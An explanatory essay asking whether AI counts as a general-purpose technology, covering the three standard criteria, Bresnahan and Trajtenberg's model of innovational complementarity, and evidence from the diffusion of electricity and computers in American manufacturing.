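# Is artificial intelligence a general-purpose technology? What the evidence on its spread shows

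## What a general-purpose technology is

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that makes further inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. The term comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who circulated a paper on the subject from 1992 and published it in a journal in 1995. Until then, most formal theories of growth had treated technology as a single number that multiplied output, so they could not describe how electricity might affect an economy differently from a minor invention.

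Scholars disagree about how many technologies qualify. Some count only two or three since the Industrial Revolution. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen, adapted from earlier historical work. The list runs from the domestication of plants to the internet and includes writing, iron and printing. It also includes ways of organising work, such as the factory system.

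### The three criteria

Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* gives three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The technology must be widely used, be capable of continuing technical improvement, and enable complementary innovation in "application sectors", the industries that use the technology and build their own innovations on it. These criteria are usually called pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning.

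Pervasiveness means that the technology spreads to most sectors, as electricity has. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, is not pervasive. The economic historian Alexander Field cites it as an invention that arguably had large effects on productivity but served a single purpose. A technology with only one function can still qualify if most sectors use that function. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey count both railways and printing presses as general-purpose technologies because nearly every kind of industry needs goods moved and pages printed.

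Improvement means that the technology gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990. It became one mostly through improvement, as engineers fitted more transistors on each chip, computing became cheaper, and manufacturers found it worth putting into products as simple as toys. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology but did not qualify when Bekar and colleagues wrote, because nobody had made them efficient enough to spread.

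Innovation spawning means that the technology makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes. The three-masted sailing ship made long-distance ocean trade practical. That trade needed a great deal of capital at high risk, so merchants developed the joint-stock company and marine insurance. People everywhere used the felt-tipped pen, another of Field's examples, but it improved only marginally on existing pens. Hardly any later invention depends on it, because a ballpoint or a pencil will usually do instead.

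None of these criteria has a threshold. Bekar and colleagues accept that the difference between general-purpose technologies and the rest is "a matter of degree", and that some technologies will always just miss qualifying. There is usually no date on which a technology qualifies either, because the technology is a growing body of knowledge rather than a single machine. For a technology as young as the current form of AI, it is therefore easier to show from the evidence how far it has come on each criterion than to settle whether it is a general-purpose technology.

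### Light bulb, dynamo, microscope

The label matters to economists mainly because of what it might imply for growth. Baily and colleagues, of the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, explain this by comparing three inventions, using labour productivity (output per hour worked) as the measure.

Cheap incandescent bulbs let people see their work better and have fewer accidents. Almost all work needs light, so the gain was considerable. Workplaces installed bulbs gradually, and during those years labour productivity grew faster than it otherwise would have. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth ended, but productivity stayed at its new, higher level.

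The dynamo turns mechanical energy into electricity. Before it, factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, but that saving alone, like the gain from the light bulb, would have stopped adding to growth once every factory had switched. Wires also freed factory owners from arranging their machines around a central source of power, so they began to design more flexible factories, which raised productivity again. Each follow-on innovation of this kind adds to growth for a while and then fades. When many of them overlap, growth stays high for much longer, and improvements in the core technology keep raising the level at which the process would otherwise stop.

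The microscope is an example of an invention that makes research itself more productive. Economists call this an invention in the method of invention, an idea they trace to Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) explain in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that double-cross hybridisation was a procedure with which breeders could produce many varieties of corn, each suited to a different locality. Similarly, optical lenses helped people who wore spectacles directly, but they also opened whole fields of science through microscopes and telescopes.

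An invention in the method of invention need not be a general-purpose technology. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse that changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious use in energy or aerospace. Some technologies are both. Baily and colleagues list printing and the computer as general-purpose technologies, and they also count the Gutenberg press, the IBM mainframe and the personal computer as inventions in the method of invention.

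Suppose a new tool makes each hour of work 5% more productive and spreads evenly to all workers over ten years. It adds about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth during that decade and nothing afterward. If follow-on inventions sustained the extra half point for fifty years, output per hour would end up about 28% higher than without the technology. The two cases look identical in the productivity statistics for the first few years, so forecasters need other evidence to judge whether a rise in growth will last.

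The comparison is a simplification, as those who proposed it admit. The light bulb had follow-on effects too, since demand for lighting led to central power stations. "Lasting" growth means growth above what would have happened otherwise, which may not appear as an acceleration. In a later article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues point out that recent productivity growth already includes the contribution of earlier digital technologies. If that contribution is now shrinking, generative AI has to make up for the decline just to keep growth steady.

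### Diffusion and productivity

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among possible users and, within each user, among possible uses. Plotted against time, the share of users who have adopted typically traces an S. A few try the technology early; then prices fall, suppliers appear, people copy their neighbours, and adoption speeds up; finally few potential users remain and the curve flattens. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve,

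share(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling, b the speed of spread and m the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Well before that midpoint the curve looks like simple exponential growth whatever the value of K. Rapid early adoption is therefore weak evidence about how far a technology will eventually spread. In these terms the light bulb had a single S-curve, whereas a general-purpose technology sets off a new one with each major application.

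Two measures of diffusion are easy to confuse. The adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or households that use the technology at all, while intensity of use is how much the adopters use it. According to Gallup figures that Baily and colleagues cite, 50% of US workers had used AI at work as of the fourth quarter of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. A worker who asks a chatbot for one email a month is included in the 50%, although that use adds almost nothing to output.

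Productivity also comes in two versions. Labour productivity rises whenever an hour of work yields more, including when the only reason is that the employer bought more equipment. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, capital as well as labour, so it captures the part of growth that extra hours and extra equipment do not explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder, and in 1956 Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". In growth rates the relation is:

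labour productivity growth = total factor productivity growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked).

The size of AI's estimated effect on productivity growth depends on the measure. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper, estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Both ranges describe the same effect, but the second is higher because better technology makes more equipment worth buying, which further raises output per hour. If capital earns a third of income and grows in step with output, each point of total factor productivity growth becomes one and a half points of labour productivity growth, which is close to the ratio between the two ranges.

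### What "AI" covers in the data

The term "artificial intelligence" covers several technologies, and different studies measure different ones. Older symbolic systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning systems extract patterns from data, and firms have used them mostly to predict and classify, for example to forecast how much of a product customers will order or to choose which search results to show. Generative AI is the part of machine learning that produces text, code, images or actions on request. It reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

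Studies that use data from before about 2022 therefore measure machine learning and its predecessors, while later data reflect mostly generative AI. Cockburn and colleagues, for example, counted scientific papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and sorted them into robotics, symbolic systems and learning. In their view, symbolic systems seemed to have stalled, robotics had little potential to change how people innovate, and only deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, looked highly general-purpose.

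Recently published papers can rely on old data. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) describes AI as a pervasive technology that spreads increasingly by becoming part of applied fields such as robotics, but its patents run from 1980 to 2019. Surveys can also group older and newer AI together. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and gives machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, so a firm can answer yes whether it uses an old forecasting model or a new chatbot.

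Conclusions about machine learning may not hold for generative AI. Machine learning needs large and detailed data sets, and Bresnahan observed in 2024 that its early adopters were mostly firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise. A worker can use a chatbot without having such data or working for such a firm, so generative AI might become pervasive where earlier machine learning did not. Machine learning has also helped physicists control the plasma in fusion reactors and materials scientists predict the properties of alloys, but these successes do not show that generative AI makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues add that economists can in principle already measure how older forms of AI affected productivity, while the effect of generative AI lies largely in the future.

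### Where economists stand

The most direct assessments concern generative AI, and they are favourable but provisional. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), another OECD paper, finds that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" and appears to show all three characteristics. Its assessment of pervasiveness was partly a judgement about potential. The trade publication PPC Land, in *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, reports that the paper cites patents in more than twenty areas of application and estimates of how many jobs the technology could affect, but also that only 8% of firms across OECD countries used any AI in 2023.

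In 2025, Baily and colleagues judged the evidence clearest for improvement, somewhat weaker for innovation spawning, and weakest for pervasiveness, because few firms outside the large corporations had adopted the technology. In their view, the ultimate test is whether businesses can use generative AI profitably at scale. By spring 2026, they saw "suggestive evidence" that it is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. They expected a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, though its size and timing remained highly uncertain. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states outright that AI satisfies all three conditions, but it does so in a short passage that names fields of application without measuring any of them.

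Field questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a category. Other economists dispute the size of the gains from AI. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* contrasts forecasts that AI will add 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the next ten to twenty years with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of about a tenth of a point. Such a low estimate is compatible with the label. Bekar and colleagues, who defend the concept, class lasers as a general-purpose technology because astronomers, shops and hospitals all depend on them, yet lasers never disrupted the wider economy as steam or electricity did. They explain that lasers fitted into the existing economy, so firms could use them without reorganising first.

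## The economic theory behind the three criteria, and objections to it

The three criteria come from a model of how firms decide how much to innovate. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) divided the economy into one sector that makes a core technology and many application sectors that buy it. Their main example was the semiconductor. Chipmakers decide how good to make their chips, while the makers of hearing aids, computers and cars decide how much research to put into their own products. Each side's research is more profitable if the other side does more, but neither controls the other's decisions. In the model, both sides therefore innovate less than would be best for them jointly.

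### How the model works

The producer of the core technology chooses the technology's quality, z, and its price. For a microprocessor, z includes the number of transistors and the clock speed. Each application sector takes the quality and price as given and chooses its own technological level, t. For a computer maker, t would include the finished computer's speed. Both sides pay for research, and each further improvement costs more than the one before.

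The central assumption concerns the application sector's payoff, π:

∂²π / ∂z∂t > 0.

Innovational complementarity means that one more unit of a sector's own innovation is worth more when the core technology is better. A computer maker that can buy a faster chip has reason to spend more on its own research. Better computers in turn increase demand for chips, so the chipmaker earns more from improving its chips. A better or cheaper core technology also attracts sectors that previously did not find it worth buying.

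The producer can recover its research costs only by charging more than a chip costs to make, and that margin lowers what users earn from their own innovations.

A small example shows how much can be lost. Suppose there is one producer and one application sector. Their innovations together yield a benefit of zt + z + t, their research costs z² and t², and each side keeps half the benefit. The producer chooses z to maximise

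½(zt + z + t) − z²,

which gives z = (t + 1)/4. The application sector has the same problem with the letters swapped, so t = (z + 1)/4. Both conditions hold only when z and t are 1/3. The benefit is then 7/9 and the research costs 2/9, which leaves a surplus of 5/9. A single owner of both businesses would count the whole benefit and choose z = (t + 1)/2 and t = (z + 1)/2, so both would be 1 and the surplus would be 3 − 2 = 1.

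The two sides would not stay at the joint optimum even if they started there. With the application sector at 1, the producer does best by cutting back to 1/2. The application sector then cuts to 3/8, the producer cuts to about 0.34, and both approach 1/3. The term zt causes these successive cuts. Without it, each side would choose 1/4 where 1/2 would be best, and they would get 75% of the possible surplus, compared with 56% when the term is included.

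A different split of the benefit does not help. If the producer keeps everything, the application sector does no research, the producer chooses 1/2, and the surplus falls to 1/4. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg make the same point about prices. If the producer sells at cost, users have the right incentive to innovate but the producer earns nothing from its research. If it could charge each user the most that user would pay, users would earn nothing from their own research. Breaking up a monopoly would therefore not remove the problem.

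A second problem arises when there is more than one application sector, because users of a core technology benefit one another without being paid for it. If a second sector identical to the first is added, the producer earns from both and raises quality from 1/3 to 5/7. Each application sector responds by raising its own level from 1/3 to 3/7. The first sector's profit almost doubles, from 0.28 to 0.54, although it did nothing to bring in the second. This is why a single large customer can matter so much. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s bought electronic components well beyond what suppliers could then make and took on part of the risk. The telephone company Bell and the computer maker IBM also helped to advance microelectronics in this way.

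Binding contracts about future technology could in principle bring both sides closer to the optimum. But such a contract also benefits every sector that does not sign it, so each sector would prefer that others sign.

The example so far explains the "too little" part of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's conclusion about innovation. A second version of their model explains the "too late" part. In it, the two sides take turns releasing a new generation of their technology, and the better each can forecast what the other will do next, the further both advance at every turn. Computer makers in 1991 knew roughly when Intel's next processor would appear and how fast it would be, so they could do part of their design work in advance. Without that information, they would have had to wait for the chip.

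The conclusion depends on some simplifications. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the producer's share of the benefit does not grow as quality rises, which they consider plausible but do not prove. They also model only the core technology and its users, then extend their conclusions to the growth of whole economies.

### What the model predicts

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg turned the model into an equation that economists could in principle estimate. Slightly simplified, it is

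productivity growth = A + β₁G + β₂S + β₃(G × S),

where G is research spending in the core sector, S is research spending in all application sectors together, and A is the growth that would happen anyway. They expected β₁ to be much larger than β₂, because a dollar of research on the core technology benefits every sector that uses it. Two countries with equal research budgets could then grow at different rates because they divide the money differently. They also expected β₃, which measures innovational complementarity, to be positive, to be highest early in the technology's life and to shrink later. Once it has shrunk, the technology no longer drives growth. They did not estimate the equation, and pointed out how hard it would be to identify all the application sectors and find data on their research.

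Because β₃ matters so much, wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. Suppose every firm in a country used a chatbot to tidy up its emails and none changed its products or its research. The adoption rate would be 100%, but a better chatbot would not give any firm a reason to innovate more. Evidence that a technology is general-purpose has to show that users innovate more when the core technology improves, and that their demand in turn pays for further improvement.

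"Wide use" is also ambiguous. Bekar and colleagues distinguish a technology with many uses from one that is widely used, since many uses may still add up to a small part of the economy. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) apply this distinction to AI in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*. They report that from 1977–1990 to 2005–2020, AI gained links to more industries than any other digital technology they compared, but its links were on average the weakest. Those data predate generative AI, so they provide little evidence about use today.

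### Why growth might slow down first

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, built a model of the whole economy to work out when the gains should appear in the statistics, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model leaves open. In their model, a new general-purpose technology has little effect until firms have developed enough complementary inputs, meaning components and equipment designed to work with it. Growth therefore comes in two phases. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while firms are developing the inputs, then grow faster once there are enough of them. The next general-purpose technology starts the cycle again.

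Adopting a new technology can lower output at first. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit a year with the old technology. The new one would let each produce 1.5 units, but only after 30 worker-years of development. If ten workers spend three years developing it, total output is 90 units a year during that time and 150 afterward. Output per worker falls by 10%, then rises by two thirds. If statisticians counted the development work as investment, the fall would be smaller or absent, which is the idea behind the productivity J-curve.

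The first model assumes that the whole economy switches to the new technology at once. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* lets sectors adopt it at different times. Each adoption sets off its own small two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence.

Bekar and colleagues show that the early slowdown follows from particular assumptions, although many economists came to treat it as a prediction of all theories of general-purpose technologies. In the early models, only one general-purpose technology exists at a time, and everyone recognises it on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life. Carlaw and Lipsey dropped these assumptions in a 2011 model where several such technologies coexist and nobody knows how they will turn out. When they simulated it many times, they found no consistent link between the arrival of a technology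 and a slowdown or surge. The effects of technologies at different stages mostly cancelled out in the totals. But growth eventually stopped if no new general-purpose technologies arrived.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread, and concluded that the theory was of doubtful use. Their result counts against models in which a boost must follow, but not against Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's basic account or Carlaw and Lipsey's, because a technology can keep growth from slowing without visibly accelerating it.

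### No threshold, and the benefit of hindsight

None of these models includes a threshold for how much complementarity a technology needs to count as a general-purpose technology. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar make the most detailed attempt to define the category, in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations* and their later review. Their definition combines the usual three criteria and applies them to a single technology or a closely related group of technologies.

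This definition rests on six characteristics. The technology has a wide range of uses, and it starts out crude and improves. It complements the other technologies that support it, as computers help engineers design better chips. It also complements the technologies it makes possible, some of which transform society or politics. Finally, it has no close substitutes in most of its uses.

One objection is that most technologies have some of these characteristics to some extent. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, accept that the difference is one of degree. Bekar and colleagues also accept this, but reply that economists routinely use categories without exact boundaries. Nobody can say exactly how many competitors turn an oligopoly into a competitive market, but both concepts are useful. This is a fair defence of the category for clear cases like electricity, but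 it helps less with AI, where two economists could agree on every adoption and productivity figure and still disagree about whether it is a general-purpose technology.

Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that AI fails the requirement of having no close substitutes, because firms could still do most of their work in the older way without AI. But Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the requirement because almost every general-purpose technology has had substitutes. Gas and electricity companies, for example, competed for the household market in the 1930s. Whether a technology has close substitutes also changes over time. Early electric lights replaced gas lamps that worked, but nothing could now replace electricity in a computer. A technology that is easy to give up in its early years may later become indispensable, so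 Vannuccini and Prytkova's argument is weak evidence about AI's eventual status.

Hindsight is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to forecast. Economists derived the criteria from steam, electricity and computing, which they already knew had succeeded. Even if successful technologies usually started slowly, a slow start does not show that a technology will succeed. To estimate the odds that it will, economists would also need to study promising technologies that failed. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (2023) describes economists' tools as helpful for understanding adoption "once a general purpose technology (GPT) is identified", which leaves open how to identify one early.

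Attempts to identify general-purpose technologies early have a mixed record. According to Bekar and colleagues, people saw the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early on, but were surprised by how far computers and the internet spread. Vannuccini and Prytkova list studies that classify carbon nanotubes and 3D printing, among others, as general-purpose technologies. Some newer models allow for this uncertainty by letting a candidate fail if other firms do not develop enough applications for it. These models are more realistic, but observers cannot use them to tell which candidates will fail.

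### Whether economic history needs the category

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies differ in any useful way from other important inventions. In a 2011 book, he uses the cotton gin and the felt-tipped pen to argue that how general a technology is and how much it matters are separate questions. He also argues that some theorists have the history wrong, for example by crediting the dynamo rather than the steam turbine with making commercial electricity possible.

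Bekar and colleagues concede that their own earlier work seemed to put too much weight on the dynamo of 1867. They also agree with historians who criticise Bresnahan and Trajtenberg for identifying the steam engine with rotary motion, since the first steam engines moved back and forth. But they argue that the general-purpose technology was the whole body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, rather than the dynamo or the turbine. They also see no problem with some inventions outside the category, like the cotton gin, having had large effects.

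They also think that theorists and historians want different things from the concept. Growth theorists need a simple class of technologies they can put into a model, usually with a definite arrival date, whereas a historian of electricity is more interested in what made it unlike steam. Some historians have still found the concept useful. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) uses it to explain why productivity in American manufacturing accelerated after the First World War, as factories reorganised around electric power.

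Theorists use the term in more than one sense. Jovanovic and Rousseau call a technology general-purpose if it is important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact", and they date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930. Bekar and colleagues leave economy-wide effects out of the definition, and note that electricity has continued to enable new inventions long after 1930. Under the first definition, general-purpose technologies affect growth by definition, and nobody can classify AI until its effects on the whole economy have lasted for years. Under the second, one can classify AI from how it develops and how firms use it, but calling it general-purpose then implies nothing definite about growth. Field's objection is strongest here. Evidence about the size of AI's effects is more useful for estimating how much it will add to output than deciding whether it is a general-purpose technology.

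### One technology or several

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one core technology with one level of quality. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021), in *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem*, instead describe AI as a system of layers. The bottom layer is chips, data storage and data processing. Above it are the platforms on which developers build models, and above those are the applications that businesses use. It follows that "AI" may be a collection of technologies with different functions rather than a single general-purpose one, an objection that Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, credit to Jacobides and colleagues.

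Vannuccini and Prytkova take the argument furthest, concluding that AI is better understood as a "large technical system", a term from the study of infrastructure such as telecommunications, than as a general-purpose technology. In the standard model, every application sector needs the same producer to improve the core technology. But makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and low-power chips, while drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained and better access to medical data. Progress in AI therefore depends on several industries that respond to different customers.

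The objection complicates measurement, because if AI becomes cheaper only because chips do, it is unclear whether to count that as an improvement in AI or a benefit of semiconductors. It is less clear that the objection disqualifies AI as a general-purpose technology. Electricity also needed generators, transformers and transmission lines, and Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's definition explicitly allows for a closely related group of technologies. Part of the argument is also out of date. Vannuccini and Prytkova wrote in 2021 that neural networks were, with rare exceptions, tied to a particular task such as recognising images or processing language. A single generative model now writes software, translates and interprets pictures, so at the level of individual models, AI looks more like one technology than it did then.

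Hötte and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the definition of AI. They used four published methods to identify AI patents among those granted in the United States from 1990 to 2019. The smallest set had 54,000 patents and the largest 595,000, and only 1.37% of the patents identified by any method appeared in all four sets. All four sets still qualified as a general-purpose technology on the patent-based measures used, though to different extents. But because the sets overlap so little, two studies of "AI" may be examining mostly different inventions.

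The layers also matter for policy. The standard model suggests that governments should support a general-purpose technology because private firms will invest too little in it. Jacobides and colleagues question whether this applies to AI, since a few very large companies already work at every level from infrastructure to applications. Such a company partly resembles the single owner in the worked example, who chooses 1 instead of 1/3. But hospitals, farms and most other users are still separate businesses, and the company has no reason to count their gains unless it can charge for them.

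### What would count against the label

Bekar and colleagues argue that evidence can show that a technology is general-purpose but can never conclusively show that it is not, because later research may find evidence that earlier research missed. They compare the claim that a technology is general-purpose to "angels exist", which no failed search can disprove. But one can disprove the claim that there is an angel in a particular room by searching the room. To be testable, a claim about AI needs similar limits, such as a date, a country and a minimum intensity of use.

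Within these limits, the model suggests what evidence would count against calling AI a general-purpose technology. The strongest evidence would be that AI kept getting better and cheaper while the firms using it developed no more new products or processes than they would have otherwise. That would mean there was no innovational complementarity, however many people used AI. It would also count against AI if use levelled off with only a few sectors relying on it for much of their work, or if it stopped improving while still too expensive or unreliable for other sectors.

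A missing surge in productivity would be weaker evidence against the label, since most versions of the theory don't require a general-purpose technology to cause one. Timing also matters. Finding in 1950 that hardly any sector depended on computers would have proved little, but the same finding in 1990, after decades of falling prices, would have been good evidence that computers were not a general-purpose technology.

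## How electricity and computers spread

Electricity and computers each took decades to reach most sectors of the American economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau compare the two using data from the 1870s to 2003. They find that electricity was more pervasive, while computing improved faster and led to more innovation. Productivity grew slowly at first in both cases, and the history of factories helps to explain why.

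### Dating the two eras

Inventions make poor starting dates for the spread of electricity and computers because each technology involved several inventions. Thomas Edison invented his incandescent bulb in 1879 and opened a large central power station in New York in 1882, but the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls did not start up until the mid-1890s. Forecasters used a mainframe computer to predict the result of the 1952 presidential election, nearly twenty years before Intel produced its first microprocessor.

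Jovanovic and Rousseau instead start an era in the year when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median sector. The era ends when the share levels off.

They measure electricity's spread by the share of an industry's mechanical power, in horsepower, that comes from electric motors. The median share across 15 manufacturing industries reached 1% in about 1894, a date they estimated by drawing a straight line between figures ten years apart. Adoption levelled off in about 1929. They measure computing's spread by computer equipment and software as a share of a sector's capital stock, which also includes its buildings, vehicles and other machinery. The median share across 62 sectors reached 1% in 1971. Computing's share was still rising when the data ended, so its era has no end date.

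The same 1% threshold is more demanding for computing than for electricity. Electric motors could in principle drive all of a sector's machines, but computers can never make up all of its capital, because firms also need buildings and vehicles. If computers could make up at most a fifth of a typical sector's capital, 1% would be a twentieth of that maximum. Electricity passed the equivalent point, 5%, around 1900 rather than in 1894.

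Prices also affect the computing date. The capital figures value equipment from every year at 1996 prices, and by 1996 computing power cost a tiny fraction of what it had in 1971. Early computers therefore count for much less than firms paid for them. If the figures used the prices of the time, the median sector would have reached 1% earlier.

### Breadth, prices and new products

Electricity spread through manufacturing quite evenly. Printing firms were among the first to adopt it, and the gap between leading and lagging industries was widest around 1919, but every industry electrified within a few decades. Computing spread less evenly. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of capital in six of 62 sectors, while some others hardly used them until after 1985.

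In both eras, the sectors that led early tended to stay ahead. Jovanovic and Rousseau measure this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if the order of the sectors does not change. The correlation is 0.64 for electricity between 1889 and 1929, and 0.56 for computing between 1961 and 2001.

Households adopted electricity and computers at about the same speed. Nearly 70% of American homes had electricity by 1929, 35 years into the electricity era, and home computers were following a similar path in 2003. The obstacles were different. Power companies found rural areas hard to reach, and electricity had few uses in the home until manufacturers developed appliances after 1915. Computers needed no new wires, but people had to learn to use them. Jovanovic and Rousseau still find it puzzling that home computers did not spread much faster than electricity, since their price fell so much more.

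Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper between 1903 and 2000, and computing became about ten thousand times cheaper between 1960 and 1999. Jovanovic and Rousseau say the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster, but the difference is smaller when measured per year. Electricity prices fell by about 2% a year and computing prices by about 21%.

Even this comparison exaggerates the difference. The computer index counts a faster machine at the same price as a price cut. The electricity index is the price of a kilowatt-hour, so it leaves out gains from motors that do more work with the same current. Better motors could not plausibly close a gap of that size, though, so computing still improved much faster.

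The prices of electricity and of equipment in general fell at about the same pace until 1960. But Jovanovic and Rousseau had no quality-adjusted equipment prices for the years before 1947, so they used the price of electricity as a stand-in for 1902 to 1946. The comparison is uninformative for those years because both prices are the price of electricity.

Their evidence on innovation comes mostly from patents, trademarks and new companies. Patents per person surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, though changes in patent law can also cause surges. Trademarks, which are easier to obtain and do not depend on patent law, followed a similar path. The value of companies newly listed on the stock market, relative to the whole market, also rose between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977.

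The timing of these surges fits, but the evidence that electricity or computing caused them is weak. If new companies were bringing in the technology, industries with more new listings should have ended up using more of it. The relationship is positive in both eras but not statistically significant, and it explains only 3% of the differences between industries for electricity and 1% for computing.

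Jovanovic and Rousseau also tested several of the theory's other predictions, with mixed results. Skilled workers earned more relative to other workers early in the electrical era and again after 1978, although the pay data combine three different measures. Share prices fell sharply in 1973–74, as they should if investors suddenly realise that old equipment will lose its value, but there was no such fall in the early 1890s. New technology should also favour younger firms, but small companies' shares did not outperform large companies' shares by more during the two eras than at other times.

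The prediction that productivity growth is low at first fits both eras better. Growth in output per hour fell as electrification began in the 1890s and picked up after 1915. It was also low for more than two decades after 1971. But the second decline began more than ten years before computing reached the 1% mark, so computing cannot have started it. Economists disagree about whether computing made it worse. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite a 2002 study that attributes much of the slowdown to the new technology, and a reply that argues the opposite.

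### Why factories took decades to benefit

American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Edison began selling it, but their productivity did not surge until the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what changed in between.

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. The shafts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the room or even the whole factory until someone repaired it.

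At first, manufacturers simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Cheaper energy made little difference to total costs, because fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product.

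During the 1890s, some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. With this "group drive", managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal. Architects could also put workshops in separate wings, which would have been very hard to reach with belts from a central shaft.

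The bigger change was "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. It looked wasteful at first because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest work, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. But once the shafts were gone, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order a product passed through them. Overhead cranes could carry heavy parts anywhere in the building. Roofs could be lighter and have skylights, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

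These changes were worth far more than the energy they saved. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901, the Columbia University professor Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, so an average factory probably gained less.

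Engineers therefore knew of the advantages about twenty years before the surge in productivity. The delay arose partly because few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new buildings. Machine makers also had to redesign their products, which they had always built for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive.

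Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. Utilities then built large steam turbines and connected more customers, and by 1919 they supplied 57% of motor capacity. Some utilities also helped customers make the change. In 1905, Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and install them for free, because buying motors did not automatically make firms more productive.

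Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how far adoption ran ahead of productivity:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a small minority to more than half. The motors had no obvious effect on productivity in that period, as output per hour grew by only about 1.2% a year and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%.

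Unit drive is a plausible explanation for the timing, but nobody collected statistics on how many factories used it. Devine uses engineering debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities to infer that it became the main system after the First World War.

David and Wright find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few unrelated inventions. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and this relationship strengthened during the 1920s.

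While electricity was spreading, the labour market also changed for every industry. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. This gave employers good reason to use labour more efficiently, whatever powered their machines. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to electrification combined with these labour market changes, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

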